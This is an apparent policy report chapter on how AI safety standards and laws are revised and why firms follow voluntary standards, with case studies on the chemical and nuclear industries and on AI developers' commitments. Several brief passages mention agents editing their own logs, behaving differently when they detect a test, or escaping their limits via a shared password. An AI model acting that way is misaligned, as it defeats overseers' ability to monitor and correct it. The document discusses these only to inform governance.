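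HTML, the language of web pages, has a "living standard" that its maintainers edit continuously, often several times a week. Anyone can propose a change online, and the editors accept it if at least two browser makers support it and someone has written tests for it.

A browser maker can run those tests and find out the same day whether its software meets the new text. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has no such test of whether it has properly assessed an AI system's effects on society. After a revision, it would have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and wait for the next audit. Continuous editing therefore suits technical standards, and some testing standards, better than it suits management-system standards.

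### A quarterly AI standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents, publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and updates it every quarter. The company takes advice from outside experts but doesn't need a vote by national bodies.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that insurers care about speed because new uses and vulnerabilities appear so quickly that statistical models based on past losses always lag behind. It recommends that standards bodies update their standards in light of incident trends. Trout works for the company, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, although his co-authors include researchers at universities and other insurers.

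### Amending a law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published it in July 2024, 39 months later. European Parliament Research expects the Act to take full effect only in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025). Supporters of standards have timetables like this in mind when they call law slow.

The first amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, went much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise text on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to a later Council text. The law entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal.

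That is slightly less than ISO's shortest path, but the case is not typical. The amendment mostly postponed duties and simplified paperwork, and everyone was under pressure to meet an August deadline. Lawmakers would probably have needed longer to agree on stricter safety requirements. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, also took about nine months from introduction to signature, but the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before.

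The EU can also change parts of a law without new legislation, through delegated acts, which let the Commission alter details that the original law has left to it. In the AI Act, these include the list of high-risk uses. The Commission consults national experts, normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments, and then adopts the text. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A delegated act therefore takes at least four months from the first public draft, and longer if the Commission has to gather much evidence. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission published a review in 2026 of whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited systems need updating. The Commission could add a high-risk use by delegated act, but a new prohibition would require an amendment to the Act.

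| Instrument | Time to first publication | Time between revisions | Who can trigger a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Usually 18 to 36 months after the proposal passes | First review within 5 years, later ones within 12 | The committee, at any time |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 18 months | Not yet revised; formal review promised by 2028 | NIST or the White House |
| IETF document (TLS 1.3) | 52 months | 10 years since the previous version | Anyone can post a draft, but a working group has to adopt it |
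| HTML living standard | Continuously edited | Often days | Anyone can propose a change; the editors decide |
| AIUC-1 | First published in 2025 | 3 months | The company |
| EU statute (AI Act) | 39 months after the proposal | First amended after 2 years; the amendment took 8 months | The Commission, by proposing an amendment |
| EU delegated act | At least 4 months after the first public draft | No fixed interval | The Commission, within limits set by the statute |

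Speed depends more on how many parties have to agree than on whether the result is binding. The slowest entries need consensus among many organisations or agreement between two lawmaking institutions, while the fastest have a single owner or a small group of editors.

### The European standards that came after the deadline

The EU's AI Act had to wait for standards. The Act states in general terms what providers of high-risk systems must do and relies on European standards for the technical detail. The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and wanted them by April 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

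The committee missed the April date. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to a complex task, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee couldn't simply adopt ISO texts.

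In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN-CENELEC, 2025). They asked the committee to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the committee would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, which it would start work on straight after publication.

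EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025 and a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July.

But a European standard gives companies its full legal benefit only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks whether the text accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, about 41 months after the original request and more than two months after the duties were supposed to start.

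By then lawmakers had postponed the August deadline. The Commission had proposed a delay in November, but in April companies were still preparing for August because the change was not yet law, *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) reported. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

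EN 18286 covers only part of what providers need. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as one of the first standards in a set that would also deal with risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

The committee's pace was normal for a formal standard. Lawmakers settled the final text of the Act only in 2024, and EN 18286 came out two years after they published it. The problem was that the Act left only 24 months between its entry into force and the high-risk duties. A committee that started from the final text and took ISO's 24-month track would have used all of that time, leaving none for the Commission's three-month check or for companies to put the standard into practice. The plan could have worked only if much of the drafting had gone smoothly while the law was still changing.

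### Nine doublings in three years

One common measure of how much AI changes while a committee works is the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Trout and colleagues estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months. Anthropic gave the same figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

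If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With *d* = 4:

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between quarterly revisions | 3 | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law | 8 | 2 | 4-fold |
| ISO's 18-month track | 18 | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| ISO's 36-month track | 36 | 9 | 512-fold |
| Latest first review of an ISO standard | 60 | 15 | 32,768-fold |

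If agents could handle one-hour tasks when a three-year project began, they would handle 512-hour tasks, or nearly 13 working weeks, by the end. With quarterly revisions, the length of task they could handle would grow from one hour to about an hour and forty minutes before the next version.

The larger numbers are very sensitive to the doubling time. With the Institute's figure of 4.2 months, the three-year factor falls from 512 to about 380, and with seven months it falls to 35. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for three years, let alone five, so the bottom row mainly shows how hard it is to predict what AI will be like when a standard has its first review.

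Even if the trend holds, a 512-fold increase in task length doesn't make a safety requirement 512 times less useful, or even show that it has gone out of date. That depends on what the requirement assumes. Consider three invented examples for agents that can currently do one-hour tasks:

- **"Keep agents from editing their own logs."** This makes no assumption about task length. It could be as useful in ten years as it is now, although companies may need new ways to achieve it.
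- **"Test agents on tasks of up to eight hours."** Agents will reach this limit after three doublings, or 12 months. A committee on the 18-month track would publish the requirement six months too late.
- **"A person shall approve every action."** If an agent takes one action a minute and each approval takes 30 seconds, a one-hour task needs half an hour of checking. A 512-hour task needs 256 hours. The requirement would still make sense on paper, but companies would be under strong pressure to approve actions without reading them.

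A committee can avoid some of these problems through drafting. It could require tests on tasks at least as long as those clients are likely to assign, instead of specifying eight hours. This wording lasts much longer, but an auditor would have more trouble checking compliance, because the company and its critics may disagree about what clients are likely to do. Laws last for decades partly because they use general wording of this kind, whereas a detailed standard needs frequent revision to stay current.

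Frequent revision also matters more than quick drafting. On ISO's 36-month track, a text is about a year old when it comes out, counting from the enquiry draft. If the next edition appears five years later, the content will be six years old when users can replace it. Cutting six months from the drafting would reduce this to five and a half years, while revising every two years would reduce it to three. A standard revised every quarter, with a month's preparation for each edition, would never be more than about four months old.

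### What speed costs

The greatest danger of moving quickly is premature standardisation, in which a committee makes a practice standard before anyone knows whether it works. NIST's advice on passwords is a well-known example from computer security. In 2003 the agency recommended passwords with a complicated mix of characters, and organisations around the world made their staff change them regularly. Bill Burr, who wrote the advice, had little data on how people actually chose passwords. Many people turned out to make small, predictable changes, such as adding a 1 at the end. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, and Burr told a reporter that he regretted much of it.

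The mistake did so much harm because employers made it a requirement in their policies, auditors checked for it, and software enforced it. An AI standard that named a particular safety test could have similar effects, and developers might also train their models to pass the test. Once companies build their procedures around a standard, they have good reason to oppose changes to it, as the banking and software associations did when they asked the US government to keep the core of NIST's framework.

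NIST tries to avoid this in its zero drafts by choosing topics with a "science-backed body of work" that are mature enough to standardise. The draft on testing will leave out specific methods. This is prudent, but the pilot won't settle the questions that most urgently need guidance, such as how to test whether a highly capable agent will stay within its limits. On those questions, a committee has to choose between publishing advice that may be wrong and leaving companies without any.

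Speed also makes it harder for outsiders to take part. The small drafting group for the European standards consisted of experts who were already active. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied in effect that working groups would still see each draft and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. But an objection has little force if the committee can publish the text anyway and address it in the next version. By then, companies may already have built their systems around the first one.

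ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). However, EN 18286 was about to enter its enquiry when the boards created the small group, so it was probably not among the six drafts that the group took over.

Outsiders had also complained before the acceleration. In late 2024, an organisation writing a report on the process asked the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the mix of experts on the committee. The dispute reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*,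 2026). A slow procedure is therefore not necessarily an open one, although speeding it up leaves less time to notice that something is missing.

Frequent revision strains volunteers. A charity that follows five standards, each with one round of comments every five years, has to respond about once a year. If all five move to quarterly revisions with comments each time, it has to respond 20 times a year. A large developer can assign an employee to this, but the charity will probably stop following most of the standards or send comments nobody has had time to think through.

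Companies that use a standard can fall behind as well. If a new control takes six months to introduce and the text changes every three months, a company will still be working on one version when the next two come out. Customers also have trouble comparing suppliers that follow different versions. According to the ISO/IEC rules, stability dates exist so that users can rely on a standard's content for a known period.

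### Keeping a changing text usable

A common way to avoid some of these costs is to keep a stable core and put the details that change into separate documents. In NIST's risk management framework, the four functions stay the same, while a separate "playbook", which NIST planned to update about twice a year, suggests actions under each. ISO and IEC can amend part of a standard without opening the rest to comments, though after two amendments the next change requires a new edition. The EU's delegated acts apply the same idea to a statute. The arrangement works as long as new findings affect only the details. If researchers found that agents behave differently whenever they detect a test, a revised annex with longer tests would not help much.

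Dated versions let everyone know which text a company follows. ISO and the European bodies put the year in the name, as in EN 18286:2026, and the editors of the HTML standard keep a permanent copy of every past version. Standards bodies can also give users time to switch. When ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 27001, their information security standard, in 2022, certified companies had three years to move to the new edition. AI would go through nine more doublings in that time, so a standard revised quarterly needs shorter transitions, or separate deadlines for urgent and minor changes.

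A change log lists what changed between versions of a standard, so companies don't have to compare them line by line. It is more useful if it also gives the reason for each change. If a safety team knows that a requirement was added after an AI escaped using a shared password, it can look for the same weakness elsewhere in its systems. Outsiders can also use the log to ask why a requirement was removed.

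Expiry dates remove texts that nobody gets round to revising. An ordinary ISO standard can stay in force indefinitely if the committee keeps confirming it, whereas a Publicly Available Specification lasts six years at most. Six years is still 18 doublings at the current pace, so a committee working on AI agents might prefer a limit of one or two years. If the replacement comes late, as the European standards did, companies are left with no current text. A committee can reduce this risk by starting the next version as soon as it publishes the current one, if it can find enough experts willing to keep going.

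## Why companies follow standards that no one enforces

Companies that adopt a non-binding standard usually hope to increase sales, get cheaper insurance, face fewer lawsuits, improve their reputation or give legislators less reason to act. Some of these benefits go to the whole industry, including companies that did nothing, so they are much weaker incentives than the benefits that go only to adopters.

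### Customers and procurement

A business that buys an AI system usually can't see how the supplier built and tested it. It can ask for a certificate instead, and a large buyer can make this a condition of the contract. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to certify their factories to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. This gave even parts makers with no interest in environmental management a strong commercial reason to adopt such a system. Andrew King, a business professor, writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that some schemes let companies show potential buyers that their production systems are superior, while others let buyers watch long-term suppliers improve. Governments are large buyers too, and in their work on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest that governments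 recognise effective private standards in their procurement rules.

Buyers mostly look after themselves, however. A bank choosing a customer-service agent has good reason to ask whether it could leak account details, but much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon, because the harm wouldn't fall on the bank. Over 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, so a customer that wants one of the most capable models has few alternatives and little bargaining power. Some buyers want a certificate only to show their own auditors, and never ask what the supplier did to get it.

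### Insurers

An insurer that expects fewer accidents from companies that follow a standard can charge them less, or refuse to cover the others. Insurers have also sometimes helped create standards. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

Suppose a company's software agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. If following a standard halves that chance, the company's insurer can expect to pay out $100,000 less a year. If the insurer passes the saving on through lower premiums, a standard that costs $60,000 a year to follow pays for itself.

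At present, insurers mostly have no such saving to pass on, because they don't price the risk. Trout and colleagues report that most of it falls under "silent coverage", meaning cyber and liability policies that insurers wrote without AI agents in mind, so a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one. Insurers may also be too trusting. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only a rough sign of a problem.

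Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. A company without cover bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it also misses the advice an insurer might have given about which precautions work.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI explicitly and to price that cover partly on tests of the system, since records of past losses go out of date quickly. Underwriters would also consider which standards auditors have checked the company against. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could encourage them to cover only companies that meet certain standards. In one survey, more than 90% of business leaders said they would like insurance tailored to frontier AI.

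But even a well-run insurance market might put little pressure on frontier developers. If thousands of insured businesses use the same model, a single defect could cause losses at all of them at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at the companies supplying the models. This is prudent, but the premiums that businesses pay to insure their use of AI would then barely reflect how safe the underlying models are.

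Insurance is weakest as an incentive for safety when the potential damage is catastrophic. A developer with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage creates an expected loss of $10 million a year. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $100,000 a year for this risk, so it could not offer a discount larger than that for eliminating it. If the developer has $20 billion to lose, victims and taxpayers would bear the other $79 billion. For such risks, Trout and colleagues suggest arrangements including government backstops and a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Members of a mutual share each other's losses, so each would have a financial reason to care how the others behave.

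### Liability

Lawsuits have the same limit, since a company can't pay out more than it has. But for ordinary harms, fear of being sued can be a strong incentive, and it is growing as the harms become more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025.

A standard can reduce a company's expected liability by preventing accidents. It can also help the company argue after an accident that it took reasonable care, although courts differ in how much weight they give that argument. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, warn that a standard can help with this argument without preventing accidents. Membership of a scheme can become a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike, which gives them all a form of insurance against future mishaps.

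Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity can also keep companies from adopting a standard, because an assessment may uncover problems and put them on record. In December 1999, US facilities held only 4.5% of the world's 14,106 ISO 14001 certificates, and Western Europe held 52%. American companies feared that certification would expose their performance to public scrutiny, while European governments had encouraged adoption by setting up a certification system that companies trusted.

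### Reputation and peer pressure

The public often judges an industry as a whole. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other chemical companies suffered for it too. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little by itself to improve its reputation.

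This gives companies a reason to set common rules and to pressure those that ignore them. King and Lenox report that the chemical industry's trade association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could find and advise the laggards. A chief executive whose company looked bad in front of its peers would be embarrassed even if the public never heard about it. In a chapter for the National Academies, Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

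A shared reputation is also easy to exploit. If nine companies clean up and the tenth doesn't, the tenth still benefits from the industry's better reputation. An industry association can work on public opinion instead of the problem. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one US chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry created a self-regulatory institution. The smaller harm was valuable to shareholders, but it doesn't show that plants had become safer.

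### The threat of regulation

Companies may also adopt a standard to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. According to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes. Mexico has rewarded individual companies by letting those certified as a "clean" industry delay inspections and possible fines.

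The threat of mandatory rules gives companies a reason to follow voluntary ones only while they believe the threat. When the Australian government decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws, companies that had followed the voluntary guardrails to avoid mandatory ones lost that reason for about seven months, until the government announced its new plans. The threat of a law also doesn't motivate companies that want the law. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, said they would welcome a reporting duty. A developer that already reports its incidents might well prefer a law that makes its competitors do the same.

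The larger difficulty is that an avoided law benefits every company, whether or not it helped to avoid it.

### A model with five firms

In a hypothetical industry of five firms, following a safety standard costs each firm $8 million and brings it $5 million in private benefits, such as extra sales and cheaper insurance. Legislators are considering a rule that would cost every firm $80 million. Each firm that adopts the standard lowers the chance of the rule by one percentage point, which saves each of the five firms an expected $0.8 million (1% of $80 million).

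If *k* of the other four firms adopt, a firm's payoffs are:

- adopt: 5 − 8 + 0.8(*k* + 1)
- stay out: 0.8*k*

| Other firms that adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

If all five firms adopt the standard, each gains 1 (5 + 4 − 8). But a firm that stays out while the other four adopt gains 3.2. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 2.2 if it stays out, so no firm adopts and each gains 0.

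A firm gains from adopting the standard, whatever the others do, if its private benefit exceeds 7.2, because adoption costs 8 and the firm's own effect on the rule is worth 0.8 to it. That effect is worth 0.8 to each of the five firms, or 4 in total, so the group gains from each adoption if the private benefit exceeds 4. If the private benefit is between 4 and 7.2, every firm would like all five to adopt, but none has a reason to adopt alone.

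Some standards benefit the companies that follow them more than others do, which helps explain why some spread much faster. A developer that follows an information security standard protects its own trade secrets and can answer its customers' security questions, so the benefit to the developer may well exceed the cost. A standard that requires two extra months of tests for whether a model could help with a biological attack mostly protects the public, while the developer pays for the tests and may lose sales to a competitor that releases first. Even if both standards prevent the same amount of harm, developers will probably need outside pressure to follow the testing standard.

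Small changes to the model lead to different results:

- **One firm has more to lose.** If the rule would cost a large firm 400, lowering its chance by one point is worth 4 to that firm. It gains 1 by adopting even if nobody follows.
- **Legislators insist on full adoption.** Suppose they ignore partial efforts but lower the chance of the rule by five points if all five firms adopt. A firm that expects the other four to adopt now gets 1 by joining them and 0 by staying out. If it expects even one to refuse, it stays out.
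- **Outsiders pay a penalty.** If the trade association or its members can impose a cost of more than 2.2 on any firm that stays out, every firm adopts.

The model also assumes that a firm either adopts the standard or doesn't. In practice, a firm might write the required documents and change nothing else. Suppose this costs 2 instead of 8, and buyers can't tell the difference. Pretending brings the firm 3 (5 − 2), not counting the effect on the rule, so all five firms will do it. Making the certificate more valuable doesn't solve the problem. If the certificate brings in 10, an honest firm makes 2 and a pretender makes 8.

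Inspection can solve it. If inspectors catch a pretender with probability *q*, and it then loses the whole private benefit *b*, honesty pays better when

*b* − 8 > (1 − *q*)*b* − 2, or *q* > 6/*b*

A certificate that customers value highly needs less policing, provided that the holder can lose it. For example, if the certificate's private benefit is 10, inspectors have to catch at least 60% of the companies that only pretend to comply, but if the benefit is 20, they need to catch only 30%.

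Economists call it "free riding" when a company stays out while others do the work, and a form of "moral hazard" when it joins without making the effort. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists both as challenges to self-regulation, along with adverse selection, in which the worst performers are especially keen to join because they have the most to hide.

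### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's response to the Bhopal disaster became the best-studied test of these ideas. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters from preventing pollution to dealing with local communities. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the programme required procedures and let each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste but didn't specify how large they should be, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

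Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of the emissions that US law requires factories to report, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the facilities. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored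 each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

Members were larger and better known than non-members, as the five-firm model predicts. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members on the relative measure. The average yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by only about 2 among members.

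But this comparison is hard to interpret because companies that join a scheme may already differ from those that don't. The scheme will look better than it is if companies that were already cleaning up are more likely to join, and worse if companies join because they find it hard to clean up and want help. King and Lenox also compared the same companies before and after they joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant on this test, partly because few companies did either. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more honestly than others. The study is therefore decent evidence that the early programme did not speed up its members' progress on pollution, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

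Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly, with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not affect the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey could make the company more likely to join the programme, which would bring in its Louisiana plant too, but that pressure would not directly cause Dow to clean up in Louisiana.

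They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, at a time when pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year. Their method assumes, as they acknowledge, that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the earlier version, which covered fewer plants, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of their calculations showed increases, of 7% to 9%.

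The programme's record on accidents is better. Among 2,963 plants over the same years, membership reduced accidents by an estimated 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%, after a similar correction for selection. Matching members' plants with comparable non-members' plants gave a reduction of only 0.66. Both estimates favour the programme, but they are too far apart to show how much it helped. The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company itself gains much more from preventing one.

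The association later strengthened the programme. King writes that, partly in response to his research with Lenox, it changed the leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He thought these changes were having a positive effect. From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an outside body. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect from this requirement. This suggests that adding auditors to an existing scheme won't necessarily make a large difference, though certification may have had a modest effect that was hard to detect because serious accidents are rare.

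The American Chemistry Council now reports a 19% reduction in the most serious category of process accidents among its members. But without a comparison with similar non-member companies, it's unclear how much of the reduction is due to the programme.

### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more favourable. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions, its legal compliance record, and the fact that facilities choose whether to join. In a companion article on nearly 3,700 facilities, they found that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without the standard.

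Some of the difference may come from outside auditors, which ISO 14001 requires and Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. The facilities also had to answer to a regulator with enforcement powers. A management system that helps a company track its emissions is more useful if the company can be fined for exceeding a limit. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the standard would work without pollution laws.

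*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* cites favourable results from Japan and the United States, but also several studies that cast doubt on whether environmental management systems improve performance. It adds that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of such a system never have an outside body certify it. Comparing certified with uncertified facilities may therefore measure the effect of certification and understate the effect of the routine itself, because some uncertified facilities may follow much the same routine.

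Many companies adopt ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, because customers demand it. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) matched companies in California that had adopted it with similar ones that hadn't, for a sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but Levine and Toffel found no fall in the total cost of injuries.

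Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A company with good managers might adopt ISO 9001 early and also do well because of those managers, which would make the standard look more profitable than it is. Still, the pattern fits the five-firm model. Companies had good commercial reasons to adopt ISO 9001, and it spread around the world, but it is meant to ensure consistent quality and did little for worker safety.

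### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, inspect and rate every plant about every two years. INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives of the other operators but doesn't publish them.

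In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. The operators also had a financial stake in each other's conduct, because they insured their plants through a mutual company that took INPO's ratings into account.

An operator that ignored INPO risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

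Rees based his conclusion mainly on interviews and documents, and had no non-members to compare with because every operator belonged to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost all companies join a scheme at about the same time. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement was due to INPO. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid over several years, despite visits from both INPO and the NRC.

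In Rees's time, most operators were utilities with regulated prices and little direct competition, which made it easier for them to share information and lend each other staff. Later evidence suggests that competition need not ruin such a system. Around the turn of the century, utilities sold about half of the US reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these plants did not get worse and, on some measures, improved. However, INPO and the NRC were watching the new owners as closely as the old ones.

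### What the successful schemes had, and what frontier AI has

In a summary of research on several industries, King says the most important feature of an effective scheme is a way to punish companies that break the rules. The second is clear and impartial checking, often by third parties. Effective schemes also tend to have a forum where members can discuss and change the rules.

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | ISO 14001 | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
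|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Outside certification bodies | INPO teams with engineers from other plants | No single body inspects all developers against one standard |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Loss of the certificate | A bad rating among peers, higher insurance costs, or a report to the regulator | No common penalty |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Factories had to report emissions, but no regulator enforced the codes | Environmental agencies enforced the underlying law | The NRC could close a plant | Some binding duties, for example in California and the EU |
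| Participation | A small minority of companies, with about a third of facilities | Any organisation can apply | All US operators | A handful of companies develop the most capable models |

Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry most in that it has few companies and one disaster could hurt them all. A single body could feasibly inspect every company, and each has some reason to want the others inspected. But the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share information about incidents, doesn't inspect their models or rate them as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates nuclear plants. A developer that leaves the Forum or ignores its advice can still release models.

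The developers also compete much more fiercely than the utilities did. An operator could share its fix for a faulty valve with a rival without losing customers. An AI developer that explains in detail why an agent escaped may reveal how it trains its models, and one that pauses a release to fix the problem gives its competitors time to catch up. In the five-firm model, such losses would add to the cost of adoption, and the private benefit would have to rise by the same amount to offset them.

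Developers can't easily solve this by punishing each other. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties that companies can agree to impose on others in their industry, because companies could use such penalties to keep rivals out. They suggest leaving enforcement to "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The NRC played this role for INPO. The October 2026 practices on agent incidents are voluntary, and California's power to fine large developers for not reporting incidents is much narrower than the NRC's power to close a plant.

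Outsiders also need a way to find out what companies are doing. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a binding law required thousands of factories to publish their chemical releases every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of those industries today, since no public register records how often each developer's agents break out of their limits.

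## How AI developers have kept and revised their voluntary commitments

Without a register of incidents, outsiders judge frontier developers mostly by comparing their promises with what they have published. Developers made two sets of promises to governments, in 2023 and 2024. They also write their own safety frameworks, which they can revise without anyone's consent. This lets a company keep its framework up to date, but also drop a rule that has become inconvenient.

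### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. (The White House Accord of September 2026 is a separate document.) The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they did.

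Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

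The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
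| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Support work on major social problems, and public education about AI | 35% |
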